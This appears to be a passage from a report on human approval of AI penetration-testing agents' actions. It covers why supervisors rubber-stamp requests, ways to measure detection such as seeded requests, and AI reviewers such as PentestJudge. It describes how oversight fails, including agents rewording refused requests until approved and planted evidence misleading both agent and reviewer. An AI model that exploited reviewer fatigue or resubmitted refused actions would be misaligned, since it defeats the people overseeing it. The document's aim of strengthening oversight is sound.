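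## When does approval become a rubber stamp, and how can that be measured?

Approval becomes a rubber stamp when the supervisor approves requests without checking them closely enough to catch a bad one. It then doesn't protect the client, even if the supervisor answers every request on time. Rubber-stamping has at least four causes: the supervisor trusts the agent too much, has grown used to the prompts, hardly ever sees a bad request, or can't recognise one from the evidence on the screen.

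Lack of time can look the same from outside. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures of such systems. A firm can check whether a supervisor is short of time by looking at their queue. The other four causes can affect a supervisor who has plenty of time.

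### Trusting the agent too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment that tested for it. In the experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a classification suggested by AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience.

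Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed earlier experiments in 2010 and found automation bias in both novices and experts. They concluded that training and instructions don't prevent it. They also described a related problem, complacency, in which people monitor an automated system less closely because other tasks compete for their attention. A supervisor with several clients has such competing tasks for most of the day.

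An approval request shows the supervisor an action the agent has already chosen. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. A supervisor might therefore judge requests better by looking at the target and the raw evidence before reading the agent's claims about them.

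### Growing used to the prompts

Anthropic ran the most direct experiment on habituation, reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is its software development agent, which can ask the user's permission before running a command. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect.

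Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

Habituation would produce that fall, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect. The testers who reached 50 prompts may have been tired, or may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Rarity also causes misses, and only one prompt among more than 50 was dangerous. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a supervisor with a client. Anthropic also used the result to support replacing most of these prompts with an automated check. Even so, a detection rate this low among more than a thousand people is hard to dismiss.

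Interviews and surveys of developers are consistent with this pattern but don't prove it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) suggests that developers review less closely as requests accumulate, but leaves this as a hypothesis for others to test.

### Missing what is rare

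People are also more likely to miss things that are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues first showed this with a simulated baggage check. When they cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

The effect also appears among experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed during screening.

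Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. But the radiologists presumably had more reason to be careful with patients they believed were real, so a difference in motivation should have produced the opposite result.

A supervisor approving requests is mostly reading rather than searching an image, so the effect may not be the same size. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* describes a closer experiment, in which Sawyer and Hancock gave three groups emails of which 20%, 5% or 1% were malicious. It concludes that attackers have the advantage when attacks are infrequent.

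Good harness controls make this problem worse in one respect. If the harness blocks everything plainly out of scope, the supervisor sees fewer bad requests, and the ones that remain are harder to recognise.

### Lacking the evidence to judge

Even an attentive, suspicious supervisor will approve a bad request if the screen doesn't show what is wrong with it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. Supervisors need to see the exact command, but it is often not enough to judge the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking command to run a setup script, where approving the command authorises whatever code the script contains.

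That paper examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. Inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt gave too little information for the user to judge the action. Some reports fall into both groups. Because the paper covers only cases where damage occurred, it can't show how often uninformative prompts cause harm.

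Some requests look harmless alone but do damage together. In the online shop example, a supervisor might approve compressing a folder, and an hour later approve sending an archive to the testing firm's server. If the folder holds real customers' details, the two approvals have let the agent export them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compared a screen that explains such combined consequences with a log containing the same evidence. Reviewers who saw the explanation made fewer unsafe approvals, understood the situation better and decided faster. The study was too small to be confident about the difference in approvals, but it is the best test of this cause because both groups had the same facts. It suggests that reviewers can miss a consequence even when the evidence for it is on the screen.

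### Finding out which cause is at work

A firm can't tell from a missed request alone why it was missed, and several causes may contribute. The firm could separate their effects by changing one condition at a time.

| Cause | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Trusting the agent too much | Reviewers catch more when they judge a request before seeing the agent's recommendation |
| Growing used to the prompts | Reviewers catch fewer as requests accumulate, and recover after a break |
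| Missing what is rare | Reviewers catch more when bad requests are more common |
| Lacking the evidence | A rested expert with unlimited time also misses the request, but catches it when given the missing fact |

The remedy depends on the cause. Shorter shifts won't help if the screen doesn't show the supervisor who really owns the target. That requires a better screen, which may do little for a supervisor who stopped reading requests two hours earlier.

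### Thirty-six people checking an agent's work

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examined where reviewers' checking failed. The researchers asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained an error that made the supplied checks fail and a comment that exposed the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, which passed the checks but violated a less obvious requirement. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

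Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 usable attempts, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Advanced programmers fixed 57%, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If the same holds for security work, a firm should choose supervisors more for their testing skill than for their familiarity with the agent.

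Participants' confidence barely indicated whether they had missed the defect. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the attempts in which they missed it. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't.

Few of the misses occurred because participants did no extra checking. In 65 of the 71 attempts, participants went beyond the required check, for instance by running the code again or asking the agent to verify its work, but only 35 attempts produced evidence that could reveal the defect. In one task, the agent's code for a customer's running bill ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily expose this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should return to zero.

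In five attempts, participants produced evidence of the defect but didn't see what it meant, and in four more they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. In the other 34 misses, they didn't have the evidence that would have revealed it. A supervisor reviewing an exploit could make the same mistake by opening the log and confirming that the server responds without checking whether the backup restores.

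Participants detected 28% of the defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their first results. Their checks were better aimed and they interpreted the results better, though they didn't check more often. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but it still suggests that feedback helps.

A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of this drop is very uncertain.

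The study probably overestimates how well people notice rare problems, because two-thirds of the tasks contained a defect. It is less informative about the pressure of live work, since participants reviewed finished code that could harm nobody. One said the tasks felt too low-stakes to deserve more effort.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

Firms can easily count approvals, but the count doesn't separate good reviewers from bad ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are bad. A reviewer who catches nine of the bad requests and wrongly refuses 10 good ones still approves 981 requests, or 98.1%.

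| Reviewer | Bad requests caught, out of 10 | Good requests refused, out of 990 | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 10 | 0 | 99.0% |
| Is careful but imperfect | 9 | 10 | 98.1% |
| Refuses 19 requests at random | 0.2 on average | 18.8 on average | 98.1% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The careful reviewer and the random one approve the same share of requests, and the perfect reviewer approves a higher share than either. An approval rate of exactly 100% over many requests is suspicious, but a supervisor who knows this can stay below it by occasionally refusing a harmless request.

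Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. An earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Most commands are probably routine, so even careful users could approve this many. The experiment with dangerous commands is much stronger evidence that many users aren't careful. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they are willing to refuse. But a developer may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, which has little to do with danger.

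The 97% also excludes actions that no person was asked to approve. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and that 62% of users have at some point used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands.

Users turn approval prompts off more often as they gain experience. New users let the agent approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to a February 2026 Anthropic study covered in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. By about 750 sessions, the share is over 40%, according to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, though The Decoder describes the difference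 as modest. These users seem to be moving from approving actions to watching the agent, which is not necessarily worse supervision. The figures don't show how their approval rate changes on the prompts they still receive.

Refusal counts can also be misleading. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, and the agent continued using a different approach. If an agent rewords a refused request until the supervisor gives in, the log will show several refusals and one approval for an action that went ahead. A firm should count one outcome per proposed action, however many requests the agent sent about it.

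### Measures that are harder to fake

#### Decision time

A supervisor who approves a request containing 600 words of evidence in eight seconds hasn't read it, because that would take two and a half minutes at an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute. Eight seconds may be enough for a one-line request, so it is important to compare decision time with the length of the evidence, which a firm can do by plotting one against the other. If long requests take no longer than short ones, the supervisor is probably judging them by something other than their content.

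Approval time is better evidence that review didn't happen than that it did. In the study of 36 people, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. But spotting a defect creates extra work, so the difference doesn't show that more time alone would have helped. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that making people wait before answering did not remove the rare-target effect in an earlier experiment.

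A gradual fall in decision time is still a useful warning. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes how people clear images faster and flag fewer of them as threats become rarer. A supervisor who decides faster each week may have become more expert or less attentive, and a separate detection test would show which.

#### Reasons

A firm can require the supervisor to write a short reason for each risky approval. A useful reason gives facts that rule out specific problems, such as "The backup restored at 13:40 and no sale is running until 18:00," rather than just "Looks fine." Dissanayake and colleagues found that checking often failed because people never asked what in particular might be wrong, and supervisors have to ask this to write a useful reason.

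Someone has to check the reasons. Otherwise, supervisors will paste the same sentence every time or have a language model write it. A second tester could check 20 approvals a month to see whether the stated facts were true when the supervisor wrote them. Writing reasons also takes time, so it makes sense to ask for them only where a mistake would do serious damage.

#### Agreement between two reviewers

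Two reviewers can judge the same requests without seeing each other's answers. Their raw agreement rate is misleading when both approve nearly everything. If each approves 98.1% of requests at random, they will still agree 96.3% of the time (0.981² + 0.019²).

Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for this purpose, removes the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

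Observed agreement is 98%, but kappa is (0.980 − 0.963) / (1 − 0.963), or about 0.46, which is moderate at best.

The overlap between the reviewers' catches can also give a rough estimate of how many bad requests both missed. Suppose the first reviewer catches eight bad requests and the second catches six, including five of the first reviewer's eight. If the second reviewer catches the same share of all bad requests, the total is about 6 × 8/5, or 9.6. Together they caught nine different bad requests, so they probably missed about one. The estimate assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. If the same false evidence from a target misleads both reviewers, they will both approve the request, and the estimate will be too low.

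### Seeded requests

The most direct way to measure detection is to insert requests that the supervisor should refuse and count how many they do refuse. The harness must not execute these requests even if they are approved, and the log must label them as tests so that nobody later mistakes them for something the agent proposed.

If a reviewer misses 10% of bad requests, their chance of catching n in a row is 0.9^n. This is 5.2% for 28 requests and 4.7% for 29. A reviewer therefore has to catch all 29 seeded bad requests in a test to show with 95% confidence that their miss rate is below 10%.

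| Miss rate to rule out | Seeded requests needed, with none missed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

The earlier cost calculations assumed that a reviewer catches 80% of harmful requests. A firm needs at least 14 catches in a row to support that figure.

A good reviewer who misses only 5% of bad requests has a 23% chance of catching all 29, so most such reviewers would fail the test. A longer test can give the same assurance while allowing one miss in 46 bad requests or two in 61.

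In the queueing example with three engagements, the supervisor settles about 50 requests in an eight-hour shift. Adding one seeded request per shift would produce 29 results in almost six working weeks and take just under three hours of reviewing time. More frequent seeds would produce results sooner but would also make bad requests more common, so the supervisor might do better during the test than outside it. Evans and colleagues inserted their cases slowly for this reason.

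Anthropic's experiment used one dangerous command per person, which measures a large group's detection rate precisely but gives almost no information about any individual. A testing firm with three supervisors needs to seed many dangerous requests per person, and should spread them across the shift, since an average can hide poor detection in the last two hours. It should also record how often each supervisor refuses good requests, because someone who refuses everything will catch every seeded request.

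#### Seeds as a remedy

Seeding may improve detection as well as measure it. Becker and colleagues had students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the displays. When they added extra displays with a known T and gave feedback, the students found more of the other Ts, with almost no increase in false alarms. In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the extra displays.

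That second result suggests that seeds should vary. If every seed contains a wrong address, supervisors may learn to check only addresses. Some seeds should have the right address but a rollback that can't work, an understated effect, or evidence that doesn't support the agent's claim.

Other results are less promising. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, though these also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted cases did no better than a second reader. The main argument for seeding is its value as a measurement.

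#### Do reviewers learn to recognise them?

If supervisors can tell a seeded request from a real one, the test will overstate how well they detect problems in real requests. No radiologist in the hospital experiment reported recognising an inserted case, but each saw only about eight in nine months.

Many airports test screeners with software that projects images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of these images. The screeners judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in a tray and 8% for bags.

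The researchers had asked the screeners to look for flaws, so the screeners may notice fewer at work. Any flaws they do notice could raise their detection rate, which averaged 88% at the airport. For example, if they always caught the 34% of images that looked wrong, they would have caught about 82% of the convincing ones.

A seeded approval request could have similar flaws. It might mention a server that appears nowhere else in the run, or arrive at the same time every afternoon. The safest method is probably to change one fact in a real pending request, much as Anthropic's vendor swapped the text of a real prompt. After the supervisor answers, the harness shows the true version for a real decision. A firm can also ask supervisors to guess, after each refusal, whether the request was a test. If they guess better than chance, the seeded requests are too recognizable and need to be improved.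 Supervisors should know that seeding happens, but not when.

### Does the checkpoint protect the client or the firm?

A failed checkpoint can do harm beyond missing an error. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, partly because of automation bias. He argued that requiring human oversight also makes a flawed system look acceptable, so an agency may adopt a system it should have rejected. When the system causes harm, the blame falls on the person who was supposed to catch the error instead of those who built and chose the system.

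The last step applies to penetration testing too. Suppose a supervisor handles 50 requests a shift, each showing a one-line command, and approves one that takes down a client's order server. The log contains the supervisor's name, but not the firm's decision to give them three clients or the design of the screen. Terra Security holds a named expert responsible for every intrusive action, which is fair only if the expert had the time and evidence to refuse.

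One reply is that Green's evidence counts only against badly designed oversight. The EDPS shares his concern that adding a human can deflect accountability, but holds that oversight can work if organisations structure it carefully and give reviewers real authority. Mitchell and colleagues likewise hold developers and deployers responsible for supporting the reviewer's attention and skill. The improvement in the second round of the 36-person study somewhat supports this reply. Green could answer that a review that misses half the defects is still a poor safeguard.

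People do sometimes catch what nothing else would. The maintainer who refused malicious code from AISI's agent is an example, though one success doesn't establish a rate. In Anthropic's experiment, people refused only six commands that the automated check allowed, while the check blocked 800 that people approved. This favours the automated check for ordinary coding prompts. But Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and exploits on a client's live systems are more like those changes than like routine coding.

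Green was also writing about governments, whose decisions often affect people who never agreed to the use of an algorithm. His point about legitimacy is weaker here because a client chooses its testing firm and can ask for proof, but that does little to help the supervisor who gets the blame.

His remedy was to require an agency to show that its proposed oversight works before relying on it. Seeded requests would give a testing firm evidence that its oversight works. The EDPS recommends treating a system as automated wherever people rely heavily on its recommendations. For a testing firm that has never measured its reviewers, the equivalent would be to plan its limits and backups as though nobody were checking.

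### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can, as far as appropriate and proportionate, remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. Those people must also be able to interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

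The duty in Article 14 concerns awareness of the bias, with no detection rate that a reviewer must reach. This is a weakness if Parasuraman and Manzey are right that instructions don't prevent the bias. A provider could warn about it in the manual and on a training slide, and the supervisor could still approve almost every dangerous request.

Article 14 probably doesn't cover a typical penetration-testing agent, because it applies only to high-risk systems. These are mainly safety components of certain regulated products and systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. Annex III doesn't list penetration testing. Its closest entry covers safety components used in running critical infrastructure, and one of the Act's recitals says that components intended solely for cybersecurity shouldn't count as safety components. Testing a client's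 high-risk system wouldn't by itself make the agent high-risk. A client that wants Article 14's protections should therefore put them in the contract, where it can also set a detection rate, which the Act doesn't specify.

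## How can one supervisor cover more engagements without reviewing less carefully?

A testing firm can usually get its agents to request approval less often, for example by enforcing more limits in code. The time this saves the supervisor depends on which requests it eliminates.

In the earlier example, an agent runs for 20 minutes between requests and each review takes 6 minutes, so fan-out is 4.3. If the agent asked once an hour instead of three times and reviews still averaged 6 minutes, fan-out would rise to 60/6 + 1, or 11. But the remaining reviews will probably take longer on average, because the requests that disappear will be the easy ones. The 6-minute average could come from two reviews of 1.5 minutes and one of 15. Automating the two short ones would remove two-thirds of the requests but save only 3 of the 18 minutes of reviewing, so fan-out would rise only to 60/15 + 1, or 5.

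The earlier queueing model, with its 15-minute deadline, gives these results:

| | 3 requests an hour, 6 minutes each | 1 request an hour, 6 minutes | 1 request an hour, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan-out | 4.3 | 11 | 5 |
| Late requests with 3 engagements | 20% | 12% | 52% |
| Late requests with 5 engagements | 41% | 18% | 70% |

If the remaining requests are still quick, the supervisor can take five engagements and be late slightly less often than before with three. This gain is much smaller than the rise in fan-out suggests. With 11 engagements, the supervisor would be late on about half the requests.

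If the remaining requests take 15 minutes on average, 37% would be late even with one engagement. If the client agreed to a deadline of 37.5 minutes, still 2.5 times the average review, 18% would be late with three engagements. The firm would have automated two-thirds of its requests, but its supervisor could still cover only about three engagements. A firm should therefore measure the review time it saves, not the number of requests it automates.

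### Rearranging the supervisor's work

**Grouping similar requests** from one client lets a supervisor recall the client's network and rules once instead of for each request. If recalling them takes 2 of the 6 minutes spent on each request, five requests take 22 minutes together instead of 30 separately. But an agent that halts at its first request can't make the other four, so grouping works mainly when the agent can propose several actions at once, such as the same harmless test on five forms.

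When requests are grouped for approval, a supervisor can miss a bad one among the good ones. If one request in a group of ten is bad, a supervisor who reads one and skims the rest has a 1 in 10 chance of reading the bad one properly. The harness should therefore highlight how the requests differ and let the supervisor refuse each one separately. Grouping can also reveal a harmful combination, such as compressing a folder of customers' details and then sending it out. A group should never mix clients, because their rules differ.

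**Ranking by risk** doesn't reduce the work, but it determines which requests wait. If three requests arrive together with a 15-minute deadline and each takes 6 minutes to review, the harness will refuse the one reviewed last. It makes sense to start with a request to undo a change that is slowing the client's payment system. The harness should rank requests by the type of action and the target, because an agent that understates an effect could otherwise send its most dangerous request to the bottom of the list. Low-ranked requests also need to move up as they age, or parts of the test may never happen.

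**Starting engagements at different times** spreads out the busy periods. Suppose five engagements each last five days, and each sends three requests an hour on its busiest day and one an hour on the others. Each review takes 6 minutes. If all five are busiest on the same day, 41% of requests are late that day and 18% are late on the other days. If a different engagement is busiest each day, about 21% are late every day. Over the week, staggering lowers the share of late requests from about 26% to 21%. It takes little effort if clients accept the dates, but it doesn't help when an outage or a model update affects every agent at once.

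**Pooling reviewers** lets one person answer while another is busy. Two supervisors with three engagements each would answer 20% of requests late. If they shared all six, 13% would be late, and adding a seventh engagement would raise that to only 16%. But each supervisor would have to know every client. If unfamiliar networks added 2 minutes to the average review, 27% of requests would be late, which is worse than keeping the supervisors separate.

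A pool also gives an agent a second chance to get a bad request approved. If one supervisor refuses an exploit and the agent asks again in different words, a colleague may approve it. The harness should show the colleague earlier refusals with the new request.

**Reviewing a random sample afterwards** takes little time because the agent doesn't wait and the supervisor reads only a few of its actions. It works well for checking whether a type of action still belongs on the automatic list, but it can easily miss a rare mistake. If 2 of 200 automatic actions were harmful, a sample of 10 would have about a 10% chance of including at least one of them, and the supervisor would have to read 155 to raise that chance to 95%. Sampling also finds harm only after it has happened, so it can't replace approval for actions that nobody can undo.

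### Why an agent with more to do may ask sooner

Letting an agent continue with other permitted work while it waits for approval saves testing time but can add to the supervisor's workload, as in the earlier queueing example. A model published in October 2026 gives another reason why the workload can grow.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies several agents that share one person. Each agent has one task and lacks one fact it needs to finish. In each period, it can search its records for the fact or do work that doesn't depend on the fact. It can also send the person a question, keep searching or working while it waits, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. The person has a fixed probability of being available in each period and answers at most one question. A central controller tries to minimise the total cost of delays, searches, interruptions and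 answers.

The model assumes that every answer and every successful search is correct, and that the controller has access to the relevant probabilities. In the model, an agent also never proceeds on a guess.

In one of the paper's numerical examples, a period of delay, an interruption and an answer each cost 1, while a search costs 0.1. The person is available half the time. There is a 50% chance that the fact is in the records, and one search is enough to find out. The expected costs for a single agent are:

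| Other work left | Search first, ask if that fails | Ask at once, search if the person is unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent that has a question and no other work should search for the answer before asking the supervisor, because a search uses few resources and the agent would otherwise be waiting. If it has other work, it should ask at once and keep working while the supervisor answers, because searching would take time away from that work.

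This makes the person 75% likely to have to answer, up from 50%, but lowers the total cost by only about 1%. A testing firm whose supervisor is already overloaded might reasonably reject that trade. The calculation covers only one agent, so it leaves out the delay that agent's question causes to others.

Wang and colleagues then consider several agents. Their main result is that no score calculated from each task alone can always determine which question the person should answer first. In their example, task A is urgent, but its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer in the records. Task B is less urgent, and its agent has a 10% chance. If only those two are waiting, the person should answer A first. If there is also a third task whose agent can't find the answer without the person, the person should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer and leave the person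 free for the third task.

The proposed policy estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other because they share one person. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its cost was on average within 0.07% of the best possible. Its cost was also 18% to 31% lower than that of three simple rules, such as always asking or searching once before asking.

Most of that gain doesn't require the pairwise calculation. A policy that weighed searching against asking but ignored the delay to other tasks came within 1.24% of the best possible cost. Accounting for that delay saved 12% with 48 tasks, but few supervisors are likely to have 48 engagements. When the estimate of the person's availability was too low, the simpler policy did slightly better on average.

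The researchers also tested the policy with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on purchasing decisions. When the person was rarely available and searching was expensive, the policy saved an average of 11% over the simpler one, but that setting had only ten cases and the results varied widely. The agents made no errors and the human was a script that always answered correctly, so the test provides little evidence about hurried supervisors.

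The model fits only some of the requests in a penetration test. An agent unsure which subdomains are in scope can search the client's signed list before asking, but it can't get permission to run a risky exploit by searching. The agent also needs records the target can't alter, because a planted document could give it a false answer. For factual questions, Wang and colleagues' advice to let agents keep searching and withdraw questions seems sensible. Using their results to schedule approvals would be unwise, because a supervisor who answers too many requests may start to approve bad ones.

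### What AI reviewers can take over

An AI reviewer can filter requests before a supervisor sees them. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are bad. The AI approves 80% of the good ones and two of the bad ones, then sends the other 206 to the supervisor. At 6 minutes per request, the supervisor spends about 21 hours reviewing instead of 100.

Whether this is safe depends on how well the supervisor reviews with and without the filter. A supervisor who catches 80% of bad requests in both cases would catch 6.4 on average with the filter and 8 without it. But if reading all 1,000 requests lowered that supervisor's detection rate to 40%, they would catch only 4 without the filter, and the filter would be an improvement. The filter may also help by raising the share of bad requests the supervisor sees from 1% to about 4%, since people miss fewer problems when problems are more common. A firm can measure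 both detection rates with seeded requests.

#### PentestJudge

Other AI reviewers grade an agent's conduct after it finishes. *PentestJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2025) tested one such reviewer on three runs by an agent that used OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The agent attacked a practice network of five Windows machines and averaged 138 tool calls per run.

Human experts helped divide the grading of a test into a tree of smaller requirements, each ending in a yes-or-no question. The questions covered whether the agent had reached its objectives, its operational security (such as avoiding unnecessary new processes) and its thoroughness (such as trying several methods before giving up). For each question, the AI judge searched the record of the run, took notes and gave a pass or a fail. The researchers treated the experts' grades as correct.

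The best judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the experts on 85% of the questions. Its F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong passes and wrong fails, was 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random answers. Grading one run cost about $9. The paper's cost comparison implies about $94 for a human expert, or roughly 47 minutes at $120 an hour.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.86 on objectives but only 0.50 on operational security, which is closer to what a supervisor worries about. The average doesn't show this weakness. GPT-4.1 scored 0.88 on operational security, although its overall score was lower. Some openly available models also missed an attack on an out-of-scope account. They checked a few of the agent's tool calls, found no mention of the account, and passed the agent without checking more than a hundred other calls.

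Clearer wording fixed some other errors. One requirement forbade brute-force password guessing against a live login. Some judges wrongly failed the agent for cracking scrambled passwords it had already obtained, until the researchers made the requirement more specific.

These results are encouraging for checking finished work, but they come from only three runs on one practice network. The models are from 2025, so newer ones may do better. Even a judge that reads only finished runs could flag the parts of a long log for a supervisor to read first.

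#### Checks that don't rely on a model's opinion

A search of the log for the account's name would have caught the out-of-scope attack without a language model. Dos Santos argues for similar checks on findings because "model agreement is not evidence." His harness, NeuroSploit, first runs fixed checks that confirm a finding, reject it or mark it for review. Several models then vote only on the findings that survive these checks. He proposes testing such a harness by inserting a fabricated tool output and checking that the resulting finding isn't reported as established.

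The Intelligent Assurance System, an automated system described by He and colleagues, works while the agent is still testing. Sánchez and Lundqvist presented it as a conference poster in 2025. It checks each action in the agent's record against the EU's AI Act and its data protection law, the GDPR, then adds short corrections to the agent's next planning prompt.

This could save a supervisor from repeating the same correction, but the check comes after the action, and the agent may ignore an instruction in its prompt. Complying with the GDPR doesn't ensure that the agent stays in scope. The survey gives no test results for the system and calls it an initial step. It also says no current system formally guarantees that a test will stay within its authorised limits.

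*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) takes a stricter approach to checking whether agents in areas such as banking and healthcare follow GDPR rules. It converts a run into a structured record and applies logical rules that flag a violation as soon as it appears. A testing firm could write similar rules for facts its log records exactly, such as which account an agent used. Other checks require understanding what a command will do, and *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (2026) finds that current guardrails mostly analyse text and do little of this reasoning.

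#### When the reviewer makes the agent's mistakes

An AI reviewer built on the same model as the agent, or a similar one, may have learned the same errors. If the agent wrongly classifies an exploit as harmless to an old server, the reviewer may do the same. Both also usually read the same evidence, so a false response from the target or an instruction hidden in a web page could mislead both.

Suppose the AI reviewer and the supervisor each miss 20% of bad requests, and both must approve an action before it runs. If their mistakes are unrelated, 4% of bad requests will get past both. But if half of each reviewer's misses are requests that neither can recognise as bad from the evidence they share, about 11% will get past both.

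In the PentestJudge experiment, GPT-4.1 tied for second place as a judge of runs by an agent that also used GPT-4.1, so a model can judge its own kind of work reasonably well. But Caldwell and colleagues don't report whether it overlooked the same things as the agent, so the experiment doesn't settle how large this problem is.

They found that each judge graded fairly consistently over five repetitions, so a majority vote among copies of one model would add little. They suggest using different model families for different kinds of question. That may reduce shared misconceptions, but it doesn't help if every model reads the same false evidence. A firm could test for shared errors by turning its agent's past mistakes into seeded requests and comparing how many the AI reviewer and a human tester catch.

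### Staffing and handover

The three staffing requirements in OWASP's standard all start at Tier 2, so a platform can claim Tier 1 without meeting any of them.

| Requirement | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| HO-016 | Reducing alert fatigue and grouping alerts | Recommended |
| HO-018 | Operators' qualifications, training and competency | Compulsory |
| HO-019 | Round-the-clock operation and shift handover | Recommended |

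The order of priority is questionable, because a qualified supervisor can still miss a bad request after seven hours of alerts. A client could make HO-016 and HO-019 compulsory in its contract. For HO-018, a record of how many seeded requests the supervisor caught, preferably including some late in a shift, is better evidence of competence than a certificate.

Round-the-clock supervision is expensive because keeping one supervisor on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before holidays. If the supervisor on duty covers four engagements, the firm needs slightly more than one employee per engagement. A vendor that advertises four engagements per supervisor should say whether it is counting supervisors on duty or on the payroll.

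At the end of a shift, the next supervisor needs to know which requests are open, which ones a colleague refused and why, what the agents have changed on each client's systems, and which approvals for whole classes of action still apply. The new supervisor should confirm those approvals or let them lapse. If the handover takes 10 minutes for each of three engagements, requests may go unanswered for half an hour unless the shifts overlap. If the harness refuses any request left unanswered for 15 minutes, it could refuse several in that time.

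A second human reviewer is most useful for the riskiest actions. In the online shop example, one reviewer who catches 80% of harmful actions leaves an expected loss of $200 from the exploit that might crash the order server. A second reviewer with the same detection rate saves another $160 if their mistakes are unrelated, or about $89 if half of each reviewer's misses are shared. Both savings are well above the $10 cost of the review.

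For the found password, the expected loss after one review is $20. A second review would save between $9 and $16 of that, so it may not be worth its cost. The second reviewer should decide before seeing the first reviewer's answer. They are more useful if they have information the first reviewer lacks, as the shop's operations manager does.

### A proposal for adding engagements one at a time

No study has tested the procedure proposed below, and its thresholds are judgements that a firm should adjust to its own risks.

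Each supervisor starts with one engagement. The firm adds another only when every condition in the middle column is met, and removes one as soon as any condition in the last column is met.

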